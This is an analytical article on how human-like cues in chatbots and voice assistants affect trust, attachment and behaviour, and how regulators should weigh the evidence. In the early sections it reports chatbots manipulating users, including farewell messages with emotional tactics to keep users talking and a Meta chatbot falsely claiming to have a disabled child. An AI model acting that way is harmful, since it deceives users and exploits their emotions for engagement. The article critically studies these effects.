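# Regulating human-like design cues in AI products

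## Human-like cues and why people respond to them

Human-like cues are design choices that encourage people to attribute human qualities to something that is not human. Examples include a chatbot's use of "I", a phone assistant's female voice and first name, and a care robot's large eyes. Psychologists call this attribution anthropomorphism. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) describes it as an inference in which people attribute human characteristics, motives, intentions or mental states to the behaviour of a non-human thing. People do this with pets, storms and gods, and have done it with conversational software since the first chatbot. In 1966 the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in the user's typing. He later wrote with shock that it could induce "powerful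 delusional thinking in quite normal people", as Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment* recounts.

Much of the research literature confuses human-like cues with the human qualities people attribute to machines. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, use "humanlikeness" for what a designer builds into a machine and "anthropomorphism" for what people make of it. A rule can control only what the designer builds. In their example, a robot with eyes moves away when someone approaches. One onlooker may conclude that the robot is frightened, another that it is politely giving way, and an engineer may see neither.

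Not every cue comes from a deliberate decision. Language models learn from human writing, so a chatbot can produce "I felt the same way" even though no designer wrote that line. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) describes the human-like behaviour of language models as both designed and emergent. A law that covered only intended cues would miss much of the human-like language that users read.

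### Four families of cues

Researchers sort cues in several ways. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) lists verbal, visual, auditory and "invisible" cues, the last of which include response time and temperature. In *Humanizing Machines*, Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025) divide them into perceptual, linguistic, behavioural and cognitive cues, each of which a designer can strengthen or weaken. For someone drafting or applying a rule, sorting by what the user encounters is more practical: voice, face and body, memory, and expressed emotion.

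Voice includes the sound of speech (its apparent gender, age, accent and pace) and the manner of speaking, such as an "um" before an answer or the pronoun "I". A common example is a phone assistant that answers aloud. Text can also imitate hesitation. In *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, Bhat and Long (2025) audited six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Replika, and found that most reveal their answers phrase by phrase, as if someone were typing. Language models do generate text piece by piece, so Bhat and Long overstate somewhat when they call this technically unnecessary, but an added delay or a row of blinking dots is a design choice.

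Face and body cues include avatars, gestures and the physical form of robots. A customer-service window with a smiling portrait and the name "Jamie" also belongs in this category. Memory is the recall of earlier conversations, as when a chatbot asks on Monday how Friday's job interview went. Expressed emotion is the display of feelings, from an "Ouch!" to a declaration of love. *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design* (Luria, 2025) reports both, along with a Meta chatbot that posted in a Facebook group that it, too, had a gifted and disabled child.

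The categories of human-like cues overlap. A trembling voice is also a display of emotion, and a remembered birthday can read as affection. The effect of a cue also depends on which other cues are present. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) reviews experiments in which non-verbal cues, such as typing indicators and emoticons, made a chatbot seem less human on their own but more human when combined with a name or small talk. Removing one cue from a product may therefore have a larger or smaller effect than expected.

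### Social habit or a search for minds

Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, who developed the "computers are social actors" account in the 1990s, argued that people apply social rules to machines without thinking. Their best-known experiment, from 1994, was based on the observation that people judge someone's work more kindly when speaking to that person than to a third party. Heyselaar (2023) describes the procedure in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. A desktop computer presented students with 20 facts about American culture, tested them, and then displayed praise for its own teaching. Ten students rated the computer's performance on the same machine, and ten rated it on an identical machine in another room. The computer had no face, made no sound, and used "this computer" instead of "I" in its on-screen text. Even so, ratings averaged 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5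 on the other one.

Reeves and Nass explained such results by evolution. For nearly all of human history only living creatures behaved socially, so the brain reacts to social behaviour as if a living creature were behind it. Very small cues can trigger this reaction. In *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* (1993), computer-literate people treated different voices as distinct agents and gave more weight to praise from another source than to self-praise, as they would with people. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) point out in *The User-In-Context Framework* that users in this line of research showed these effects even while they denied that a computer deserved social treatment.

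The politeness result did not replicate when Heyselaar repeated the experiment in 2022 with 132 people. Both groups gave an average rating of 5.7. The effect size was −0.03 in Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, where 0.2 usually counts as small. Heyselaar suggests that computers have lost their novelty, and predicts that chatbots and robots will soon stop seeming like social actors too. The data don't support that prediction well, because the experiment used a machine stripped of human-like cues. Its null result is therefore weak evidence about a product with a warm voice and a long memory. Participants may also have assumed that the two computers shared their data, and been polite to both. The replication does undercut the claim that everyone responds socially to any computer, whatever their experience. *The impact of college students'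 social anxiety on human-machine trust* summarises a later revision of the theory, in which users build up separate habits for dealing with machines as they gain experience.

The main alternative is the three-factor theory in *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007). According to this theory, people anthropomorphise a thing more when it brings their knowledge of humans to mind, when they want to understand or predict its behaviour, and when they lack company.

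Human-like cues work mainly by drawing on what people know about humans. Eyes or a voice can make people think of a person, as Epley explains in Chicago Booth's *are you looking at me*. Wanting to understand a product can also lead people to see a mind in it, even without such a cue. Waytz and colleagues asked 32 people to rate 30 gadgets, including Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. Some participants read that the owner could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on top of them when they pressed snooze. Others read that it would do one or the other and that the owner couldn't choose which. On a seven-point scale of how far the gadgets seemed to have minds, intentions and emotions, unpredictable gadgets averaged 2.02 and predictable ones 1.69. Both scores are low, though participants had been told to answer literally. They also rated the unpredictable gadgets as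 less attractive and less efficient, so people can see more of a mind in a product without liking it more.

Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test of this part of the theory in *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*. They studied 885 people in the United States and again found that the less controllable a gadget seemed, the more people anthropomorphised it. The same effect presumably makes people more likely to anthropomorphise chatbots that give varied and often surprising answers, even if those chatbots display no name, face or feelings.

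The evidence linking loneliness to anthropomorphism is weaker. *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* reported a successful replication of the original finding with 178 people: lonelier participants attributed more human traits to gadgets. The study of 885 people found little or no such link, and Chambers (2024), in *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism*, describes the results of the studies in between as mixed. The larger study deserves more weight, partly because the researchers fixed their plan before collecting the data. However, it covered gadgets, pets and supernatural beings, not companion chatbots. Lonely people may well seek out these chatbots more than others do without seeing any more of a mind in them.

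The choice between the two accounts matters to regulators because it affects what a warning can achieve. If people respond out of habit, a user who knows that a chatbot is software will still respond to its human-like cues. If they respond because they have inferred a mind, better information should weaken the response, and Fabes and colleagues cite evidence that people who understand chatbots as statistical models do react differently. The two accounts overlap, since eyes and voices automatically bring to mind what people know about humans. People also seem able to respond emotionally to a chatbot while knowing what it is. Bhat and Long describe research in which middle-school students called ChatGPT "supportive" and "understanding" while acknowledging that it was artificial.

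### Liking, trust, attachment and persuasion

Arguments about human-like AI often treat four outcomes as one. Liking means finding a product pleasant or engaging. Trust is willingness to depend on it, which researchers measure by what people say (self-reported trust) or do (behavioural trust). Too much trust can lead people to rely on a system beyond its competence, while too little can lead them to refuse help from one that works. Attachment is an emotional bond. Persuasion is a change in what people believe or do because of what the system tells them.

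A common measure of attachment is separation distress, the sadness people feel when contact ends. In the interviews for *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), nearly every emotionally bonded user expressed strong distress at the thought of losing access to the AI or their shared memories. This was different in kind from a customer's annoyance when a tool goes offline. Persuasion requires neither an emotional bond nor a mistaken belief that a human is speaking. Columbia University describes an experiment by Sandra Matz in which people who knew that AI had written a message were as likely to be persuaded as people who thought a human had.

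Human-like cues can affect some of these outcomes without affecting others. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of the same language model that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship. The relationship-seeking versions showed humour and simulated emotion, claimed lived experiences, disclosed things about themselves and expressed interest in the user. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. On scales from 0 to 100, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the versions that avoided a relationship. Sadness at the end of the week's conversations was 6.0 points higher. Helpfulness ratings differed by 0.2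 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

So the same cues raised liking and attachment but did not change how useful users judged the product to be. The relationship-seeking versions' lead in engagement shrank from 11 points to 4 by the twentieth session, while separation distress grew, mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. A regulator who looked only at satisfaction scores would have concluded that the effect was wearing off. Trust is not a reliable proxy for the other outcomes either. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) tested more and less human-like versions of a chatbot in six countries and found that the more human-like design did not raise trust everywhere.

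Kirk and colleagues varied the cues together, so regulators cannot tell from their trial whether the humour, the simulated emotion or the self-disclosure caused the effect.

### Why companies and users want the cues

A company can profit from several of these outcomes. The consumer group Public Citizen argues in *Chatbots Are Not People* (2023) that the more human-like a chatbot seems, the more likely users are to enjoy it, trust it and form something like a social bond with it, which makes it an attractive marketing channel. Public Citizen quotes Michael Atleson, an attorney at the US Federal Trade Commission, who said the appeal of these tools is that they tap into "unearned human trust".

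The most direct gain for companies is the extra time users spend. A 2025 study by the Harvard psychologist Julian De Freitas and his team, reported by Columbia University, examined 1,200 chatbot farewell messages. More than a third used emotional tactics to keep the user from leaving, such as "I exist solely for you". People who received these messages stayed longer and disclosed more. Longer use benefits companies that sell subscriptions or count active users, and personal disclosures help them tailor products and advertisements. Human-like cues may increase disclosure only slightly, though. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants felt comfortable sharing personal information whichever version they used (the average was 68 out of 100), and relationship-seeking added only about 2.5 points.

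Products can also become more human-like without anyone planning to exploit users. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale. They point out that developers usually train models to win approval in short exchanges. Since relationship-seeking replies are most appealing at first, this approval overstates how much people will like them later.

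Users have their own reasons for wanting human-like products. Familiar conversation takes less effort than learning an interface, and Xiao, Ng and colleagues list benefits in teaching, virtual health care and legal tools for people without legal training. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* describes lonely users who turn to companion chatbots (chatbots offered for friendship, romance or emotional support) because they seem safe, free of judgement and always available. Any support may matter a great deal to people who have nobody else to turn to. The evidence on whether companion chatbots leave users better off is mixed. A large Japanese study linked companion use to higher well-being, most strongly among the very lonely, while other studies link intensive use to lower well-being and greater dependence. The trial by Kirk and colleagues found no discernible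 benefit to psychosocial health from four weeks of conversation.

The demand extends well beyond companion apps. A third of the British adults in that trial had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year. They used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT for this far more often than products designed for it.

### The regulatory question

A lawmaker can restrict a cue, require disclosure, or leave the cue alone. A restriction bans the cue, limits it to some users, or requires it to be off by default. A disclosure rule lets the company keep the cue but requires it to tell users something, such as that they are talking to an AI. China and New York both adopted laws on human-like AI in 2026, but lawmakers in most other places have not yet chosen an approach.

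Luria favours less human-like defaults, arguing that a chatbot can offer emotional support without saying "I also feel that way sometimes" and that most users already know they are not talking to a person. Clare Huntington, a family-law scholar at Columbia, has a related objection to relying on disclosure. Disclosure addresses the danger that people mistake a chatbot for a human, but she thinks the bigger danger is that they become attached to it as they would to a human. By contrast, Phillips and de Visser doubt that anyone can design anthropomorphism away, and Xiao, Ng and colleagues want designers to match the strength of the cues to what a system can do.

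These positions are hard to judge for human-like design as a whole. A synthetic voice that reads out a recipe and a chatbot message that pleads with a teenager not to log off are both human-like, but few people would want the same rule for both. Each cue has to be assessed separately, by asking which of the four outcomes it changes, by how much and for whom, and whether telling users about it would make any difference.

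## Judging whether a cue changes trust, attachment or behaviour

The claim that human-like chatbots raise trust can rest on very different evidence, such as an experiment that changed several cues together, a questionnaire after a five-minute chat, or reactions to a chatbot that people only read about. A regulator who wants to base a rule on a study should therefore check whether the researchers varied one cue or several, whether they recorded what participants said or what they did, and whether participants used the product once, used it for weeks, or only imagined using it. The regulator should also check who took part and whether there were enough of them to support the conclusion.

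The work of Schimmelpfennig and colleagues is a good case to try these questions on. It is a large project with real conversations, and they use it to argue against blanket restrictions on human-like design.

### The ten-country experiment

The project had two parts and 3,500 participants. In the first part, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted in their own language for about four minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, about everyday subjects such as food. Afterwards, 68% rated the chatbot as somewhat or completely human-like, and 75% rated it as conscious. But when the researchers asked people to explain in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. The flow of the conversation came up in 32% of answers and reply speed in 22.5%. Evidently, people will endorse a belief on a rating scale even if they would hardly have thought of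 it otherwise, which is a good reason to treat self-reports with care.

The second part tested cause and effect with 2,400 people, 400 each in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Each person talked to one of four versions of the same model, which combined high or low surface design with high or low conversational sociability (a 2 × 2 design). High surface design meant a human emoji, a name such as Alex, informal language, and replies that varied in speed and length. Low surface design meant a robot emoji and an even, neutral delivery. With high conversational sociability, the chatbot was warm and empathetic, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. With low sociability, it stayed factual. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

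Combining the surface design and sociability cues raised ratings of human-likeness by 0.386 points on a five-point scale, compared with the version that was low on both. Surface design alone raised them by 0.204 and sociability alone by 0.181. These add up to almost the same as the combined effect, so neither group of cues seems to have amplified the other. But the results can't separate the effects of individual cues within each group. The name, the emojis or the uneven reply speed may have made the chatbot seem more human, so this result could not justify a ban on human names.

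The full bundle also led people to send more messages (d = 0.25). The researchers measured behavioural trust with a game in which each participant received 100 points, convertible into money, and chose how many to hand to the AI. That amount was tripled, and the AI decided how much to give back. People who had talked to the most human-like version handed over practically the same amount as those who had talked to the least human-like one (d = 0.002). Self-reported trust did not rise significantly across the whole sample either.

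Both behavioural measures are hard to interpret. The sociable version asked follow-up questions, and people tend to answer questions, so the extra messages don't necessarily show a wish to keep talking. The chatbot also wrote more, and the researchers suspect that it and the participants drew each other into longer exchanges. In the trust game, participants read that the AI was motivated to maximise its own points, and a few minutes of warm small talk may do little to offset such a plain warning. The game also measures whether people expect the AI to be generous, whereas someone who follows a chatbot's advice on medication is relying on its knowledge. Behaviour is better evidence than a questionnaire only if the task resembles the behaviour the regulator is worried about.

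### Testing for no difference

When a difference is not statistically significant, there may be no real difference, or the sample may have been too small to reveal one. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) lists confusing these two cases among the most widespread misreadings in the scientific literature. An equivalence test can distinguish them. Schimmelpfennig's team used the common version, called "two one-sided tests", and *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) is a practical guide to it.

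Researchers first set the smallest effect that would matter in each direction. They then run two tests, one for each direction, to see whether the data rule out an effect at least that large. If both tests succeed, any remaining difference is too small to matter by that standard. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the two limits gives the same answer.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues set the limits at d = −0.2 and d = 0.2. With roughly 600 people per version, the 90% interval around the trust-game result runs from about −0.09 to 0.10, well inside those limits. In a Bayesian analysis, the data for every pair of versions were at least 11.9 times as likely under no difference as under a difference. Both results are positive evidence that the human-like bundle left the average amount of money entrusted almost unchanged.

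The limit of 0.2 is debatable. Tomek and colleagues stress that no universal rule sets it and that it should depend on the consequences of acting on the result. More than a billion people use chatbots, so a regulator might care about an effect of 0.1. The researchers also wrote a preregistration but never formally filed it because of an upload problem, so no public record shows that they chose the limits in advance. Neither objection weakens the result much, since the interval also excludes nearly all effects larger than 0.1. However, an average of zero can hide opposite reactions in different groups, and the researchers believe they found some.

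### Sample size and the country findings

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at a 5% significance level. To compare two groups of equal size, the number of people they need in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. Detecting d = 0.2 takes about 390 people per group, and detecting d = 0.4 takes about 98. Because the formula squares d, an effect half as large needs four times as many people.

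The whole sample, with about 600 people per version, was large enough to detect effects of about d = 0.16. Each country had only about 100 people per version, enough to detect effects of about d = 0.4, which is larger than the effect on messages in the whole sample. If the human-like bundle changed trust by d = 0.2 in one country, a comparison of this size would fail to detect it about seven times in ten.

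The most striking country results point in opposite directions. In Brazil, human-like design made people more willing to use the AI again, more engaged and more inclined to see it as a friend, and they reported trusting it more. In Japan, people who used an AI with a human-like surface but factual conversation were less willing to use it again, less inclined to see it as a friend and less trusting. The researchers suggest that Japanese users may be quicker to notice inauthenticity because they are familiar with human-like machines. The mismatch between the human-like surface and the factual conversation could explain the result equally well.

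Both patterns could also be partly noise. With 100 people per group, a difference is significant only if d exceeds about 0.28, so significant effects tend to be overestimated. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* (Brysbaert, 2019) describes this as a standard problem of small studies. The researchers also estimated effects on six outcomes for three versions in six countries, 108 estimates in all. Even if no version had any effect, about five of these would be significant by chance.

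Comparing countries requires even larger samples. A significant effect in Brazil and a non-significant one in Egypt do not show that Brazilians and Egyptians react differently. To detect a difference of 0.2 between the effects in two countries, researchers would need about 780 people per group in each country, or more than 3,100 in total. The country samples also cannot show that the cues had no effect. Even if a country's trust result had been exactly zero, the 90% interval would have extended about 0.23 on either side, beyond the limits of the equivalence test.

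Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call their country results exploratory and decline to draw definitive conclusions about any country. Yet they also describe the effects as "culturally contingent" and call for culturally informed governance instead of universal rules. The data better support treating the results as exploratory. They give a Brazilian regulator reason to commission a larger study before considering a rule specific to Brazil.

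*CompanionSim* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) asked 3,646 people in India, Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States to rate chatbots in written conversations. Trust was generally higher in India and Nigeria, but people's reactions to human-like behaviour did not differ significantly between the four countries. This suggests that general attitudes should be assessed separately from the effect of a cue, although it doesn't prove that the reactions were the same. The ten-country data show a similar gap in general attitudes. On the five-point scale of human-likeness, the average was 3.98 in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Mexico and Nigeria, against 3.29 in Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United States. Such a gap may justify more concern about misplaced trust in some countries, but it doesn't show which cue a regulator should restrict there.

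The recommendation against blanket restrictions also suits the researchers' employer. Three of the four work for Google, which sells conversational AI, and the fourth did the work while at Google Research. They state that Google had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish, and they have made their data and code available. *CompanionSim* has three authors, all with a Google affiliation, and one of them, Mark Díaz, worked on both projects. A regulator should want confirmation from researchers without ties to Google, although these ties don't make the results wrong.

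### Single cues and correlated impressions

Some of that confirmation comes from researchers at two universities in mainland China, who studied investment advice, a higher-stakes subject than food. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people ask a chatbot how to invest their savings. They separately varied the chatbot's picture (a human photo or a computer), its name (David or a code such as "bot#156") and its writing style (friendly or machine-like). The friendly style raised perceived human-likeness by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale and the photo by 0.20, while the name made no difference. No cue or combination of cues significantly changed people's trust in the chatbot's competence or their emotional trust in it.

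In the same data, people who saw the chatbot as more human also trusted it more. The correlation was 0.39 for trust in its competence and 0.59 for emotional trust. Reani and colleagues conclude from this that anthropomorphism increases trust. But they randomised only the cues, so something else could explain the correlation. Someone who already likes AI, for example, may find a chatbot both more human and more trustworthy, whatever its name or photo. A rule can change only the cue, so the randomised comparison is more relevant.

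The randomised comparison is evidence against a large effect of tone on trust, but it can't rule out a small one. The friendly style raised perceived human-likeness by about 0.18 standard deviations. If the whole correlation between human-likeness and emotional trust (0.59) were causal, that would raise emotional trust by about 0.1 standard deviations (0.18 × 0.59). With about 630 people in each group, the experiment had 80% power only for effects of about 0.16 standard deviations or more.

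An overall trust score may also miss changes in one component of trust. *Tricking into trusting?* reports an experiment with 617 people on two cues in ChatGPT, visible typing and addressing the user personally. The researchers measured trust in the system's ability, integrity and benevolence, and the typing cue raised trust in its benevolence. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, found a similar correlation among 270 Reddit users. After the analysis controlled for how intelligent an assistant seemed, people who saw it as more human-like also rated it as more benevolent, but not reliably as more able or more honest. A user who thinks a chatbot means well may confide in it or accept its sales pitch without rating its knowledge any higher. However, Krämer, Kühn and Horstmann (2025), in *My AI is not My (Virtual) Friend*, report that human-like design cues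 in chatbot conversations did not foster trust.

Language models make it hard to vary just one cue. For *CompanionSim*, the researchers had a Gemini model write 2,240 conversations, most of them with an instruction to display one behaviour, such as claiming a personal history. An automated check found the intended behaviour in 84% of the conversations with such an instruction. It also found the chatbot validating the user's feelings or thoughts in 57% of the conversations whose instructions had not asked for it. Anyone who relies on a "single-cue" study of a chatbot should therefore ask whether the researchers checked what it actually wrote.

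### Transcripts, short chats and long use

The *CompanionSim* participants read other people's conversations with the chatbot rather than talking to it themselves. Human-like behaviour slightly lowered their trust in it, and the largest drops tended to come when the chatbot claimed a relationship with the user, using phrases such as "my darling". An endearment that puts off an onlooker might still please the user it is addressed to, and Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't support direct conclusions about users.

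*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two experiments in Germany, one in which people read about a chatbot and one in which they used one. In the first, 862 people read a news article about a medical chatbot. When the article stressed the risks of AI, describing the chatbot as precise and objective raised trust by 0.48 points on a seven-point scale, compared with no such description. Describing it as warm raised trust by 0.28 points, but this gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In the second, 868 people chatted with a bot about brain–computer interfaces. Some met "Kai", which had a human avatar and a warm style, and others met "InfoBot", which had a chip icon and a terse style. Kai raised people's sense of a relationship with the chatbot by 0.54 points but did not significantly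 change trust. The experiments also differed in subject, so the different results can't be attributed to format alone. Still, a regulator who relied only on the article experiment would have expected machine-like wording to matter most and would have missed the effect on people's sense of a relationship.

A combination of cues can thus create a bond without raising trust, so regulators cannot use evidence on trust to decide whether to restrict a cue over concerns about attachment. Short experiments are also a poor guide to attachment. A single session could not have revealed the separation distress that grew during the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues.

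The ten-country project's null result on trust comes from a single session in which people typed for a few minutes to a model that is now more than two years old, about low-stakes subjects. The researchers expect that voices or robot bodies might provoke stronger reactions, and that requests for medical advice, financial advice or support in a crisis might provoke different ones. They also set guardrails against deception, which in the first part of the project stopped the chatbot from claiming to have a body or emotions.

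The sample was selective too. In the second part, the researchers excluded 1,212 people, most for failing an attention check, and kept 2,400 responses. Inattentive people also use chatbots, and may be more easily swayed by a friendly manner. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call for separate research on children, older adults and lonely people, so the experiment offers little evidence for or against a rule for minors.

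## Voice and speaking in the first person

People have more to react to when a chatbot speaks than when it shows the same words on a screen. They notice the speaker's apparent age, sex and accent, as well as prosody (the rhythm, stress and changing pitch of speech). Hesitations and interjections such as "oh, great" can make a synthetic voice sound less like a recording.

How easily a designer can change one of these features alone depends on how the product produces speech. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods that ChatGPT used in late 2024. In Standard Voice Mode, one program turned the user's speech into text, a language model wrote a reply, and another program read the reply aloud. Here a designer can add an "um" to the reply without changing the voice, or replace a young voice with an old one without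 changing the wording. In Advanced Voice Mode, a single model took in audio and produced audio. Instructing such a model to be warm and expressive may change both its wording and its delivery.

Text-only chatbots also use "I", but designers of voice assistants have treated the pronoun as a cue in its own right. Apple's guidance for Siri advised against personal pronouns, according to *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), which reports an experiment on both voice and "I".

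### Spoken answers and the word "I"

In this experiment, 2,165 adults in the United States asked what appeared to be a language model 20 prewritten questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone received the same text answers, and about half of the participants, chosen at random, also heard a female synthetic voice read them aloud. The answers began either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". After each answer, participants rated its accuracy, said how risky it would be to rely on it if it was wrong, and said whether they would check it elsewhere.

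People who heard the voice saw the system as more human-like and rated its answers as more accurate. The voice made no overall difference to the risk ratings, to people's plans to check the answers, or to how trustworthy they found the system as a whole. The risk result means little, because participants rated how serious a mistake would be, which depends mostly on the topic. The result on checking is more reassuring, since overrating an answer about a medicine does less harm to people who look the medicine up anyway. But participants only stated their intentions, and nobody observed whether they followed through.

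In *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026) re-analysed data from 1,485 of the participants and found that the voice had a small effect. It raised perceived human-likeness by about half a point on a scale that runs to 25. They report an odds ratio of 1.12 for rating an answer as completely accurate, which compares people who heard the voice with the average of the two groups. Compared with people who only read the answers, the ratio is about 1.25, so if half of the readers gave that rating, roughly 56% of the listeners would.

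Cohn and colleagues tested whether age changes these reactions. Gen Z, aged 18 to 26, saw the system as less human-like than the other generations did and trusted it less. Baby Boomers found it more human-like than average but rated its answers as less accurate than average, so people who see a machine as more human-like don't always believe it more. The voice had much the same effect on ratings in every generation, but each generation had only about 185 people with the voice and 185 without, so the researchers could have missed a modest age difference in that effect.

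The experiment can't show that a voice makes people believe false information, because all the answers were correct. The higher accuracy ratings were, if anything, closer to the truth. Listeners also read each answer as well as hearing it, and this repetition could have made it more convincing whether or not the voice seemed human. A comparison with a flat, mechanical voice would have helped to settle this. Experiments with robots vary how human a voice sounds, but people in those experiments are also reacting to the robot's body.

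The word "I" had even less effect. It did not make the system seem more human-like or trustworthy overall. In the full sample, it raised accuracy ratings and lowered risk ratings for answers about medication, but had the opposite effect for answers about careers. *Believing Anthropomorphism* tentatively suggests that "I" implies expertise on medicines but only opinion on careers. The re-analysis found no effect of the pronoun, so the medication result is weak support for a rule.

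This was also a mild test of first-person wording, because the pronoun appeared only once per answer, in a stock opening that people may have stopped reading. A regulator can learn little from the result about sentences such as "I felt the same way", in which the chatbot also claims to have feelings. But the result does suggest that requiring chatbots to write "the system" instead of "I" would achieve very little by itself.

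Google reviewed the ethics of the experiment and owns the data, which other researchers can see only on request. Mark Díaz, one of the researchers who did the re-analysis, also worked on the ten-country project and *CompanionSim*.

### Four weeks of voice conversations

Finding out whether people grow attached to a voice takes more than twenty ready-made questions. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial by MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. Written instructions made the neutral voice more professional and the engaging voice more responsive and expressive. The text group used ChatGPT with its default behaviour.

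Participants used the text version for an average of 4.35 minutes a day, the neutral voice for 5.56 minutes and the engaging voice for 6.16 minutes, about 40% more than the text version.

The researchers also measured emotional dependence, which covers distress at separation and the feeling of needing the chatbot. With daily use held constant, the neutral-voice group scored 0.07 points lower than the text group on a five-point scale, and the engaging-voice group scored 0.11 points lower. These differences are small, about 0.10 and 0.15 standard deviations. The voice groups also reported slightly less loneliness and less compulsive use. The advantages faded among heavy users, and those who had the neutral voice socialised less with other people and reported more compulsive use than heavy text users did.

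The analysis behind these results in effect compares text users and voice users who spent the same number of minutes with the chatbot, but voice itself changes how long people spend. If voice makes people more dependent by keeping them talking longer, this comparison removes an effect that a regulator would want to know about. A developer would therefore be wrong to cite these results as evidence that voice protects people from dependence.

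Based on the researchers' own figures, this could reverse the apparent advantage of voice. Across the trial, each extra unit of daily use went with 0.10 points more dependence. If the unit is a minute, as their plots suggest, the engaging-voice group's extra 1.81 minutes correspond to about 0.18 points, which more than cancels its 0.11-point advantage. In a plain comparison of the randomly assigned groups, the engaging-voice group would then be about 0.07 points *more* dependent than the text group. The same calculation gives about 0.05 points more for the neutral voice. This follows from the arithmetic of regression, whether or not the extra minutes cause dependence. These estimates are rough, and the differences remain small.

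Holding use constant also makes the groups less comparable. Six minutes a day was ordinary with the engaging voice but well above average for text, so someone who typed that long was probably keener on chatbots to begin with, and may have been more prone to dependence for that reason. The researchers also adjusted for the first measurement of dependence, which was taken after a week of use, so their estimates leave out at least part of any effect that appeared in that week.

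The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers can compare the three versions with each other but cannot tell whether any was better or worse for people than no chatbot. On average, participants were slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less by the end, but the researchers acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The three versions also differed in what they said. An automated check classed 47% of the text chatbot's messages as empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. People disclosed more about themselves in text, perhaps because they could type in public without anyone overhearing. So the wording or the privacy of typing may explain differences that look like effects of sound.

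On the live ChatGPT service, the pattern was the opposite. Phang and colleagues ran automated checks for signs of emotion on 398,707 conversations and found most of these signs three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But users of the live service choose whether to type or speak, and someone who wants help with a document will probably type, while someone who wants company may prefer to speak. The trial removed that choice, so it is better evidence of how voice affects people. The data from the service are more useful for finding where emotional conversations take place.

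Fang's team randomly gave voice users either a male-sounding or a female-sounding voice. In an exploratory analysis, participants who heard a voice of the opposite sex ended the trial 0.17 points lonelier and 0.16 points more emotionally dependent, which are larger differences than those between voice and text. The random assignment makes this result more credible than the trial's findings about personality or past chatbot use. However, the researchers examined many characteristics in this way, and some would have looked important by chance. The result justifies a new trial, which would be easy to run, but not yet a rule about male and female voices.

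### Hesitations and tone on the telephone

The clearest evidence that a vocal cue changes behaviour comes from Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*. They studied a chatbot that telephoned 11,000 truck drivers to offer them work for YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches drivers with loads. The researchers randomly varied whether the bot disclosed that it was a chatbot, whether it used interjections such as "well" and "super", and whether it used filler phrases such as "that, uh".

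In the plain version, without disclosure or human-like additions, roughly 85% of drivers responded and 35% showed interest in the load. The other versions changed these shares by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Version of the call | Drivers who responded | Drivers who showed interest |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | −11.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Interjections | +5.6 | +10.1 |
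| Fillers | +7.3 | +19.7 |
| Interjections and fillers | +7.3 | +13.3 |
| Interjections, fillers and disclosure | +1.8 (not significant) | +15.0 |

Disclosure therefore reduced responses to the company's calls by about 11 in every 100, but did not detectably reduce interest. The 95% confidence interval excludes a fall in interest of more than about 2.4 points. Most of the drivers who dropped out when they learned the caller was a bot probably wouldn't have wanted the load anyway. A company that opposes disclosure laws because it loses responses should have to show that it also loses business.

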